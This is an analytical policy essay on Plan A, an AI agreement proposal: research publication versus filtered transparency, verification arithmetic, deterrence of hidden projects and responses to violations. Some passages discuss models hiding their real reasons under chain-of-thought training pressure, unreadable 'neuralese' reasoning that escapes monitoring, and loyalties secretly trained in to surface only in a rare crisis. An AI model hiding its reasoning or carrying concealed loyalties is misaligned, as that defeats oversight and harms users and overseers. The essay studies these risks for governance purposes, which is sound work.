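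Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, noted that the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

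The details that outsiders needed to check the estimate were the ones that could help a competitor or a hidden project, so redaction could not remove the harm of publication without also removing the benefit. METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR's own staff disagreed about some of the evidence, which makes the problem worse because readers could not examine that evidence and decide which side was right.

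Even so, according to thezvi, the conclusion led many readers to expect faster progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A redacted report can therefore inform the public if readers trust whoever wrote it. Inspectors employed by two rival governments might find that trust harder to earn than METR did.

Publication would also give regulators far more to read. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post, one contributor imagined a 200-person American regulator overlooking a risky Indian technique while its staff also received complaints about a biased European model and an overly persuasive Brazilian one. Suppose such an agency gets 10,000 complaints a year, of which 20 are serious, and can investigate 500. If it chose at random, it would find one serious problem a year on average. If sorting the complaints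 made serious ones ten times as likely to be chosen, it would find about ten. The contributor thought AI assistants would help, but doubted that they could fix a dysfunctional agency.

Governments would then have to act on what they learned. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, supports broad public knowledge of how AI systems work and how companies train them. But it argues that nations sign agreements to get something better than a contest of strength, citing the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure as an example. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that open research would be a significant improvement even if governments had to muddle through each dispute. The reply is a fair defence of publication as a source of information, but it does not answer the critic's objection.

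### Whether cheats could predict what readers will look for

The AI Futures Project also expects publication to deter cheating in declared data centres, because a company might guess which tests a small team of inspectors will run on its logs, but not what the public will try.

Suppose there are *N* possible ways to analyse the logs and *v* of them would expose a particular disguised run. If readers try *k* of them, chosen at random, the chance that at least one exposes the run is

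$$P = 1 - \binom{N-v}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

The table uses 100 possible analyses, five of which would work.

| Who reads the logs | Chance of exposing the run |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who always use the same 10 analyses, which the cheat knows | 0% |
| Inspectors who pick 10 at random | 42% |
| Inspectors who pick 30 at random | 84% |
| Public readers who try 60 between them | 99% |

Much of the improvement in oversight comes from unpredictable tests, which inspectors can achieve by choosing their tests at random and keeping the choice secret. They could also use AI systems to run more tests. The public's remaining advantage is that someone may think of an analysis that isn't on the inspectors' list.

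Public readers are also at a disadvantage because Plan A's public database would record their requests. A company that was cheating could learn which searches were popular and disguise its next training run to evade them, though it could not alter the records of its last one. European inspectors do not have this problem, because they can make a company switch off the logging of their tests.

The METR researcher also thinks publication would help enforce vague rules. Many AI companies say they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought, since a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to hide its real reasons. Several have reported training on chains of thought by accident. It is hard to define in advance how much pressure is too much, but if the training code and results were public, researchers at rival companies could point to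 a particular run and argue that it broke the spirit of the rule.

How well redacted logs would work depends on the violation:

| What the company does | What would expose it | Would redacted logs show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a training run out of the log | Computing time that no logged job explains | Probably, if the totals are public |
| Splits a large run into many small "experiments" | The timing of the jobs and the files passed between them | Perhaps |
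| Trains on chains of thought against the rules | The code that scores the model's answers | Probably not |
| Uses a banned model design | The code that defines the model | Almost certainly not |

For example, a campus with one million chips has 24 million chip-hours available each day. If the logged jobs, idle time and repairs add up to 22.8 million, the missing 1.2 million chip-hours would keep 50,000 chips busy all day. Anyone could do that subtraction without seeing any code, and the totals would do little to help a hidden project.

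Filtered transparency could let the public check that a company has accounted for its computing time, but not that it has labeled each job correctly. Inspectors would have to check the labels, which they could do with full access to the code.

### Whether shared methods remove the reason to race

The AI Futures Project expects companies to race less for better algorithms if they have to share them. Its main example is AI reasoning that humans cannot read, sometimes called neuralese. Today's models write out their reasoning in words, so people can check it for signs of deception. A model might reason better if it passed long lists of numbers from one step to the next, but nobody could easily read them. Many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning, but each company has a reason to explore the alternative because it fears that a competitor will develop it first.

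If all research were public, a company would see at once whether anyone else was seriously trying to develop models with unreadable reasoning. It would also know that if it tried, its models would become harder to monitor and it could not keep the benefits to itself. Under filtered transparency, the company could keep its method from rivals, so it would again have a reason to develop one. It would also have a reason to persuade the inspectors that unreadable reasoning was safer than it sounds.

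One commenter on the launch post objected that this neglects the advantage of being first. The size of that advantage depends on how long rivals take to catch up. If a method costs $200 million to develop and earns an extra $100 million a month until rivals adopt it, the company recovers its costs in two months. Secrecy might give it a lead of a year. Publishing might still leave it three months, enough to make a profit, if rivals have to train new models before they can use the method.

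A breakthrough worth $1 billion a month would recover the same cost in six days. Publication would therefore discourage small improvements more than breakthroughs, even though regulators most need to prevent breakthroughs. Rivals on the campus could shorten the lead by copying a promising method before its inventors finished developing it, but they might not recognise its value that early.

Another commenter compared published research to other public goods, which companies tend to underfund because everyone can use them for free. Companies might cut their research budgets or choose research that is useless without their own data or hardware. They would also try to exploit any ambiguity in the definition of "research". A member of the AI Futures Project replied that less investment in algorithms was "a feature, not a bug", since the group wants most progress to come from additional chips.

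Publication could also speed up research. On the podcast, Reserve co-founder Nevin Freeman argued that many researchers care less about money than about the pleasure of solving a problem and the recognition they get for it. He recalled that DeepMind and OpenAI published a lot in their early years, probably because they needed to do so to attract good people. He expected total research transparency to restore that recognition inside companies with far more money, and progress to speed up unless governments banned particular lines of research.

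Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, said that he basically agreed and found this plausible. He said the slowdown had to come mainly from regulation, which would be extremely hard to do well. He also thought Freeman's argument was a good answer to people who fear that openness would kill progress. It is, but it also weakens the case for openness as a way to slow research, because the enthusiasm that sustains useful progress also sustains dangerous progress.

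The leakage estimates make it possible to ask how large the incentive effect would have to be. In the earlier timeline, the help a hidden project gets from published methods depends on *L* × ln *a*, where *L* is the leakage and *a* is the factor by which monitored methods improve each year. If a rule with leakage *L*₀ would let methods improve by *a*₀ a year, publication leaves the hidden project no better off only if it brings the yearly improvement down to

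$$a = a_0^{\,L_0 / 0.67}$$

| Yearly improvement if research stays restricted | Rate needed to match filtered transparency (47% leakage) | Rate needed to match algorithmic security (14% leakage) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 times | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |

The first row uses Dean's very uncertain guess about the present rate of progress. If methods would double in efficiency each year under filtered transparency, publication would have to slow that growth to about 60% a year just to offset the extra leakage. It might do that by making research less profitable. But if Freeman is right and publication makes research faster, the hidden project gains from both more leakage and more progress to copy.

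The racing argument is therefore a weak reason by itself to choose publication. Filtered transparency would also do little about the incentive, unless governments let the supervised companies read each other's research. Sharing research this way would remove most of a secret method's commercial value without making the method public, and a company tempted by neuralese could still check that its rivals were not building it. But many more people would know each method and could leak it.

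### Loyalties trained in secret

A developer could train a model to favour a company, a politician or a government while appearing neutral. The model might give bad advice to a competitor, or help one side in a constitutional crisis. Shaping a model's behaviour already takes a complicated mix of data, instructions and scoring rules, so a developer could conceal a loyalty by keeping some of that material secret.

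According to the AI Futures Project, total research transparency would basically remove this danger. American and Chinese monitors would track every step of training for each frontier model, and the records would be public. If a company misled people about a model's goals, a reader of the records could trace the model's behaviour back to the training that caused it.

That seems too optimistic, because Plan A would keep some of the training data in a database that no human can read directly. A public log might show that a company had trained its model on a certain file without revealing the file's contents. Outsiders could test the finished model for suspicious behaviour, but a loyalty designed for a rare crisis might never show up in a test.

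Finding the loyalty would be difficult even if all the data were readable. If 1,000 of a billion training examples carried it, someone who read a million examples at random would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and might not recognise it. AI systems could read the whole collection, but the public would need systems from several developers, because one built by the suspected company might share the loyalty.

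Filtered transparency would give fairly good protection against one government hiding a model's loyalty from the other. Chinese inspectors who found that an American model secretly favoured the American president would have strong reason to complain. Filtered transparency would give citizens much less protection from their own government. Each government could order its companies to build in censorship or surveillance at home and keep quiet about the other doing the same. With public records, any reader could expose such an arrangement. The AI Futures Project accepts that the two governments could still defeat total research transparency by colluding to keep secrets from the rest of the world.

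A similar problem arises when a company accuses its regulator of political bias. The regulator may be punishing a company it dislikes, or the company may be complaining about a reasonable decision. If the research were public, voters could look at the evidence behind the decision. Under filtered transparency, a judge could examine it in a closed hearing, but everyone else would have to accept the ruling without seeing the evidence.

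Governments could reduce the downside of this protection by publishing only the records that show how a company shapes a model's values, such as its instructions to the model and its rules for scoring answers on political questions. Those records would help a hidden project much less than a more efficient training method would. The company could still hide a loyalty elsewhere in the training data, so inspectors would have to check that the published records were complete.

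### Safety research that companies might avoid

The AI Futures Project concedes that publication could also discourage companies from looking for faults in their own models. A company might prefer tests that its model is sure to pass, which the group calls "safety theater".

Companies sometimes disclose embarrassing facts, as they did when they reported that they had accidentally trained on chains of thought, but they can usually choose what to say and when. Under total research transparency, a journalist could read about a worrying test result before the company's engineers had worked out what it meant.

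Plan A has a partial remedy for companies avoiding tests, because anyone could buy compute on a research campus and run those tests. A company that expected outsiders to find a problem anyway would gain less by not looking for it. Governments could also require a standard set of tests for every model, so that running them would not suggest that a company had something to hide.

Filtered transparency gives a developer less reason than publication does to avoid research that might embarrass it, because only inspectors, and perhaps other companies, would see the results. The developer might still worry that inspectors would delay its product, but that worry exists under either rule. Publication is most likely to discourage research that neither outsiders nor regulators would know to ask for, such as a follow-up to odd behaviour that only the company's own engineers had noticed.

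## How high the detection rate needs to be

Suppose inspectors under an AI agreement had a 70% chance of finding a hidden project before it built a dangerous system. Someone who thinks that a single successful hidden project could cause human extinction would consider 70% far too low. A defence planner might first ask whether the inspectors would find the project early enough to stop it. A government tempted to cheat might decide not to try, because the inspectors would probably catch it.

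These people apply different standards. The first wants near-perfect detection, the planner wants detection in time to respond, and the would-be cheat cares whether the risk of discovery outweighs the gain from cheating. The probabilities, gains and losses in the calculations below are illustrative.

### Near-perfect detection

The argument for demanding near-certain detection is that a hidden superintelligence might do irreversible harm, so catching later violators would not make up for missing one. Inspectors would also have to catch every attempt. If they have a 99% chance of catching each project and ten projects are started while the agreement lasts, the chance that they miss at least one is about 10%. With a 95% chance of catching each, it is about 40%.

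No agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, according to Harack and colleagues. They think the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 achieved rather high certainty, but only after years of careful negotiation and by concentrating on one kind of activity. Still, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the treaty prohibited the possession of Soviet SS-23 missiles after 1988, yet the United States learned in 1990 that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating some. None of the three countries was a party to the treaty, so it was unclear whether the Soviet Union had broken it.

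People who ask for more certainty may also have other motives. According to the foreword to Allan Krass's book on verification, written at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable. Since opponents of an AI agreement can always ask for slightly better detection and supporters can always call the existing level good enough, it would help if both sides said in advance what detection rate they would consider sufficient.

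It is also strange to require near-perfect detection if the alternative is an unrestricted race. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog described Plan A as a bet in which the United States gives up some of its lead in exchange for several years of alignment research, knowing that China will cheat in small ways and eventually leave. That bet could be worth making even with a detection rate well below 99%.

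The agreement could also fail without anyone cheating. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI agreement had a 5% chance of political collapse each year, it would have about a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would do little to reduce that risk, and could increase it if the extra inspections caused quarrels.

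### Detection in time to respond

Arms-control negotiators have usually accepted less than certain detection. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, gave the best-known version of their standard in 1988. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. Small violations might go undetected under this standard, but they would not matter much.

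The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has quantified a similar idea. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity because a country might be able to make a bomb from that much. It aims to detect the diversion of weapons-ready plutonium within about a month. Its early planning goals also included a detection probability of 90–95% and a false-alarm rate below 5%.

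An AI agreement could set the same three goals, for quantity, time and probability. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest something like a quantity goal for declared data centres. An operator would account for how its chips had been used and show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a large training run.

The quantity goal is harder to set for AI than for plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb may fall a little as designs improve, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI system could fall quickly as methods improve. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the number they considered significant, and lower it faster if researchers published the improved methods.

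Whether a given system of inspections is good enough also depends on who is being inspected and what the other side could do about a violation. The Foreign Service Journal suggests three questions:

- Are the methods of detection better than a cheat's methods of evading them?
- Does the treaty meet the country's needs, given the other parties' records and the consequences of a violation?
- Could the country reverse the damage in time?

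The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* uses similar criteria, including the parties' past compliance and the difficulty of responding. By these criteria, an AI agreement with good inspections could still fail because nobody could undo the damage once a hidden project had succeeded.

The time available for discovery is shorter than the time the project needs, because governments must also confirm the evidence, decide what to do and act. If the project needs *T* years, the response takes *R* years, and inspectors have a chance *d* of finding it each year, the chance of finding it in time is

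$$P_{\text{in time}} = 1 - (1 - d)^{T - R}$$

The table uses the earlier timelines for a hidden project when monitored methods triple in efficiency each year, and assumes a response takes 18 months.

| Hidden H100-equivalents and disclosure rule | Years the project needs | Years left for discovery | Chance of finding it in time, at 20% a year | Yearly chance needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
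| 500,000, filtered transparency | 8.9 | 7.4 | 81% | 27% |
| 500,000, total research transparency | 6.3 | 4.8 | 66% | 38% |
| 3,000,000, filtered transparency | 5.4 | 3.9 | 58% | 45% |
| 3,000,000, total research transparency | 3.8 | 2.3 | 40% | 63% |

If governments cut their response time from 18 months to six, the chance of finding the last project in time rises from 40% to 52%, even if they find projects no sooner.

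Some delay may be built into the inspections. Harack and colleagues distinguish the moments when a state carries out the activity, commits to a record of it, lets the other side check that record, and faces enforcement. The inspecting government wants short gaps between these moments, but the inspected government may prefer longer ones because information about its work becomes less sensitive with time. If an agreement lets a developer keep its records sealed for a year, that year has to count as part of *R*.

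The formula also assumes that the chance of discovery is the same every year. The Foreign Service Journal notes that an on-site inspection shows only one place at one time. A project might be easiest to find while its owners are moving chips and building a site, and much harder to find afterward. In that case, a calculation based on the first year would overstate the chance of discovery.

Governments may also disagree about which violations are significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written during the Cold War, argued that Soviet violations were often militarily significant, and gave a new missile and a set of missile-tracking radars as the most serious examples. But the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which clearly violated the treaty limiting missile defences, was of little use for shooting down American missiles. Governments could disagree in the same way about an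 extra 50,000 AI chips, which one might see as a harmless accounting error and another as the start of a secret laboratory.

### Making cheating a bad bet

Inspectors don't need to catch every cheat if the risk of getting caught stops most governments from trying. Let *p* be the probability of detection, *B* the gain if the project stays undetected, and *S* the loss if inspectors catch it, with both measured against keeping the agreement. The expected value of cheating is

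$$(1 - p) \times B - p \times S$$

Cheating does not pay when this is negative, which happens when

$$p > \frac{B}{B + S}$$

Suppose that getting caught costs a government 4 units, through sanctions, lost trade or the other side's decision to resume the race.

| Gain if undetected (*B*) | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 40 | 91% |
| 100 | 96% |

A fairly poor inspection system can deter a violation that brings a small advantage. But a government might believe that having the first superintelligence would let it disarm its rivals and stay in power permanently. Few penalties are large compared with that, so deterring such a government would take a detection rate almost as high as the near-perfect standard requires.

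An undetected project can still fail, so its expected gain is smaller than the prize. If the prize is worth 100 and an undetected project has a 10% chance of winning it, *B* is 10 and the threshold falls to 71%. The Plan A scenario's claim that a hidden project isn't worth attempting if its chance of victory is below 10% therefore depends on the stakes. A 10% overall chance of a prize worth 100 is worth 10, which is more than the loss of 4 even if inspectors catch every project that doesn't win.

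The commenter thought China might cheat simply to slow the United States down, but that motive is a better reason to expect China to sign the agreement than to cheat. China would get this separate benefit by signing, whether or not it then cheated. If inspectors caught a Chinese project, the United States might speed up again, so a government that valued the slowdown would have more to lose by cheating.

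*B* also depends on how much the government fears its own project. Suppose success is worth 10, but there is a chance *k* that the project produces an AI nobody can control, which would cost the government 50. Then

$$B = 10 \times (1 - k) - 50 \times k$$

When *k* is 10%, *B* falls from 10 to 4 and the detection threshold drops from 71% to 50%. When *k* is 15%, the threshold is 20%. If *k* is above about 17%, the government would not want the project even if nobody could detect it.

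This helps with the earlier dispute over whether fear of AI would stop governments from cheating, or whether each would still gain from slightly exceeding any limit. The participant who doubted that fear would be enough thought that fear determines where governments set the limit, but that whether they respect it depends on honour, collusion and transparency.

Both arguments are plausible, but they apply to different violations. A government that fears superintelligence has a strong reason not to build one in secret, but it may be much less afraid of a model that is 10% better than the agreement allows. Inspectors therefore matter most for small breaches. The required detection rate for these is lower because the gain is smaller, but they are harder to detect, and several of them could add up to a large one.

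Deterrence also depends on what the potential cheat believes. If inspectors have an 80% chance of finding a project but a government thinks the chance is 50%, the government may still try to cheat when *B* is 10. Inspectors could correct this mistake by showing some of what they can do, though that might help a cheat evade them.

Raising the chance of detection would be fairly cheap in declared data centres. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Governments can't install such hardware in data centres they haven't found.

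### Why most alarms could be false

An alarm is weak evidence if violations are rare. Suppose inspectors screen 100,000 industrial sites with unusual electricity use, and one in 1,000 contains illicit AI chips. Their test flags 95% of the illicit sites and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 95 illicit sites and 1,998 innocent ones, so only about 5% of the alarms are correct.

In general, if *b* is the share of sites that are illicit, *s* the chance that the test flags an illicit site, and *f* the chance that it flags an innocent one, then

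$$P(\text{illicit} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s \times b}{s \times b + f \times (1 - b)}$$

If only one of the 100,000 sites were illicit, fewer than one alarm in 2,000 would be correct. That case may be closer to the real problem of finding a single hidden project.

More tests help a lot if their errors are independent. In the table, inspectors raise an alarm only if a site fails every test.

| Number of independent tests | Illicit sites flagged, out of 100 | Innocent sites flagged, out of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
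|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 1,998 | about 5% |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| 3 | 86 | about 1 | 99% |

The extra tests remove nearly all the false alarms, but inspectors miss 14 illicit sites instead of five. Real tests would also make some of the same mistakes as each other. For example, all three might flag a secret military computer centre that does not train AI, because it has unusual power use, large cooling units and guards who refuse to answer questions.

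The same arithmetic applies to testing people. A member of the AI Futures Project expected lie detectors and privacy-preserving checks to give governments great confidence by 2040 that no hidden project existed. Even a lie detector that was 98% accurate would wrongly accuse 2,000 out of 100,000 honest engineers.

False alarms weaken deterrence as well as wasting inspectors' time. If a government that keeps the agreement still has a chance *h* of being punished by mistake, cheating does not pay only when

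$$p > \frac{B + h \times S}{B + S}$$

With *B* at 1, *S* at 4 and no mistaken punishments, the threshold is 20%. It rises to 28% if the chance of mistaken punishment is 10%, and to 60% if the chance is 50%, because a government has less reason to behave well when it may be punished anyway.

### What happens after an alarm

The formula for deterrence assumes that a cheat suffers the loss *S* once inspectors find its project, but the other governments might do nothing. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms-control specialists, called the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. It concluded that governments need to deal with compliance problems quickly and effectively.

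If they respond to only a fraction *r* of detected violations, and an unanswered project continues as if nobody had found it, deterrence requires

$$p \times r > \frac{B}{B + S}$$

With *S* at 4 and *B* at 10, inspectors need a 71% chance of detection if a response always follows, and 89% if a response follows four times in five. If a response follows only half the time, even perfect detection is not enough.

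In a set of questions for studying past violations, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, listed possible responses ranging from inaction and a revised agreement to sanctions, military improvements and force. It also asked whether the two sides differed in stakes and resolve, and what the violator could do to withstand a response. These questions apply well to AI, because a government close to building a decisive system would have strong reasons to delay an investigation. It could offer talks, blame a contractor or promise to open the site next month.

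Plan A relies on what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each government could destroy the other's new data centres, but knows it would lose its own in return. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, faults it for offering no procedure short of destruction. It says the plan lacks one because a rule acceptable to the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and neither would want other countries to have the deciding vote.

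The critic also contrasts the plan with nuclear deterrence, where radar stations can detect a missile launch and both sides know it. The signs of an AI takeoff, in which capabilities rise very quickly, would be much less clear, and experts would argue over them before concluding that one had probably begun. A leader might also destroy the data centres for reasons unrelated to a takeoff. For example, if the American economy depended more heavily on AI chips than the Chinese one, China could gain an advantage by destroying both countries' supplies.

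Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed form of deterrence, states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this deterrence would be harder to achieve than its proponents acknowledge. A government needs to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to sabotage it.

In reply to the critique, a member of the AI Futures Project said that the group had debated how much structure to give the regulations and still thought its choice was best. The group would accept a better design for an international institution if someone proposed one, and might work on one later. The critic answered that the lack of structure was itself an obstacle, because leaders in Washington and Beijing would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle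 disputes. The critic's argument is more convincing, because even if the group is right that a loose agreement would be better than a race, both governments have to be willing to sign it.

Another critic of Plan A worried more that the officials reading the evidence might dismiss missing chips as a clerical error, or accept a weak safety case because they wanted the project to succeed. The AI Futures Project's own list of ways the plan could fail includes regulators who defer too much to companies and decision-makers who underestimate risks because they are biased towards their own success. The group usually proposes to deter cheating by ensuring that cheaters would lose more than they gain. This can discourage a government from hiding chips, but it doesn't ensure that officials interpret ambiguous records honestly.

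A permanent body could investigate such cases. According to the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*, most major modern arms-control agreements have organisations for implementation, verification and compliance. But international organisations have tended to lack satellites and sensors as capable as those of the United States. An AI agreement's investigators might therefore depend on American intelligence that they could not check and that China could dismiss as fabricated. The Heritage Foundation also disputed that the US–Soviet complaints commission would reliably produce satisfactory answers. A forum for complaints is useful, but it doesn't oblige the other side to stop the activity in question.

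Governments could at least decide in advance how much evidence each response requires. Let *C* be the harm from responding to an innocent government divided by the harm from ignoring a real project. A response is worthwhile when the probability of a real project exceeds *C* ÷ (1 + *C*).

| Response | Cost of a mistake, compared with missing a real project | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | One thousandth | 0.1% |
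| Inspect the site | One fiftieth | 2% |
| Suspend some declared AI work | One quarter | 20% |
| Attack the site | Equal | 50% |

When the single test in the earlier example flagged a site, it was right about 5% of the time. That would justify an inspection, though an agreement would need enough inspectors for about 2,000 sites. If two independent tests flagged the same site, the probability of a violation would rise to 69%, which is enough in this table to justify an attack. But if the tests were not independent, the true probability might be 10%, and governments would be bombing innocent sites. They would have to check whether their evidence is independent before relying on such a table.

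Penalties short of destruction would make a response more credible. Harack and colleagues describe a way to encrypt a newly trained model with two keys, one from each government. The inspecting government would withhold its key until it had settled any doubts about the training, and the developer could not use its expensive model in the meantime. They also mention a more hypothetical system in which licences control how fast declared chips run. A government that caught its rival in a small violation could reduce the rival's capacity by a few percent until the problem was fixed.

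Both methods would let a government penalise a country for a hidden project without destroying its data centres, though neither would stop the chips in the project itself. The other country could retaliate by slowing the accuser's chips, so the two sides would still need a rule for ending the dispute.

### When publication is worth the added risk

The detection rate also determines how much harm publication does. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody attempts a hidden project, and a 30% chance that inspectors miss it or governments fail to stop it. Publishing research raises an unstopped project's chance of success by 20 percentage points. The added risk is

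$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 20 = 1.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the chance of missing the project is 80%, the added risk is 4.8 points. Publication is worthwhile only if its benefits, including better regulation, reduce the risk of a comparable catastrophe by more than that. If bad regulation would otherwise have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, publication would have to prevent 9% of those catastrophes in the first case and 24% in the second.

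The calculation can also be turned round to find the detection rate that publication requires. Let *a* be the chance of an attempt, *Δ* the number of points that publication adds to an unstopped project's chance of success, and *G* the number of points by which publication reduces other risks. Publication is worthwhile when the chance of finding and stopping the project exceeds

$$1 - \frac{G}{a \times \Delta}$$

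The table keeps *a* at 30% and *Δ* at 20 points.

| Reduction in other risks from publication | Chance of stopping a hidden project that publication requires |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 83% |
| 2 points | 67% |
| 3 points | 50% |
| 4 points | 33% |
| 6 points or more | 0% |

Nobody has measured either side of this trade-off. RAND says leaked algorithmic insights could save adversaries years of work. It reports that the compute language models need to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That makes a substantial *Δ* plausible, but it doesn't establish that 20 points is right. On the benefit side, the AI Futures Project expects in its *ai 2040 transparency plan* that public discussions of safety cases would be very well informed under total research transparency and not informed under algorithmic security. These are the group's judgements, and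 a better-informed discussion might not lead to better rules.

The comparison also depends on what governments would do instead of publishing. Suppose the 20 points are the difference between total research transparency and algorithmic security, and that the added success is proportional to leakage. Under the AI Futures Project's leakage guesses, moving from filtered transparency to publication would add only about 7.5 points. The added risk would be 0.7 points with a 30% chance of a miss and 1.8 points with an 80% chance. But filtered transparency would already provide some of the benefits of publication, so *G* would be smaller too.

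Publication could also change the chances of a miss and of an attempt. Suppose an unstopped project would succeed 30% of the time without publication and 50% of the time with it. If publication also helped the project finish sooner, raising the chance of a miss from 30% to 40%, the added risk would be 3.3 points instead of 1.8. If it also tempted more governments to try, raising the chance of an attempt from 30% to 40%, the added risk would be 5.3 points. Publication might instead deter attempts, since a secret project has less chance of getting ahead when its rivals share everything they learn. If the chance of an attempt fell to 20%, with the chance of a miss still at 40%, the added risk would be 1.3 points.

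The subtitle of *total research transparency would be nice* describes the hoped-for benefit as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Stopping requires a government to act. If publication would reduce other risks by 3 points when officials acted on every serious warning, it would reduce them by only 1.5 points when officials acted on half. In the second case, publication would require a 75% chance of stopping a hidden project instead of 50%.
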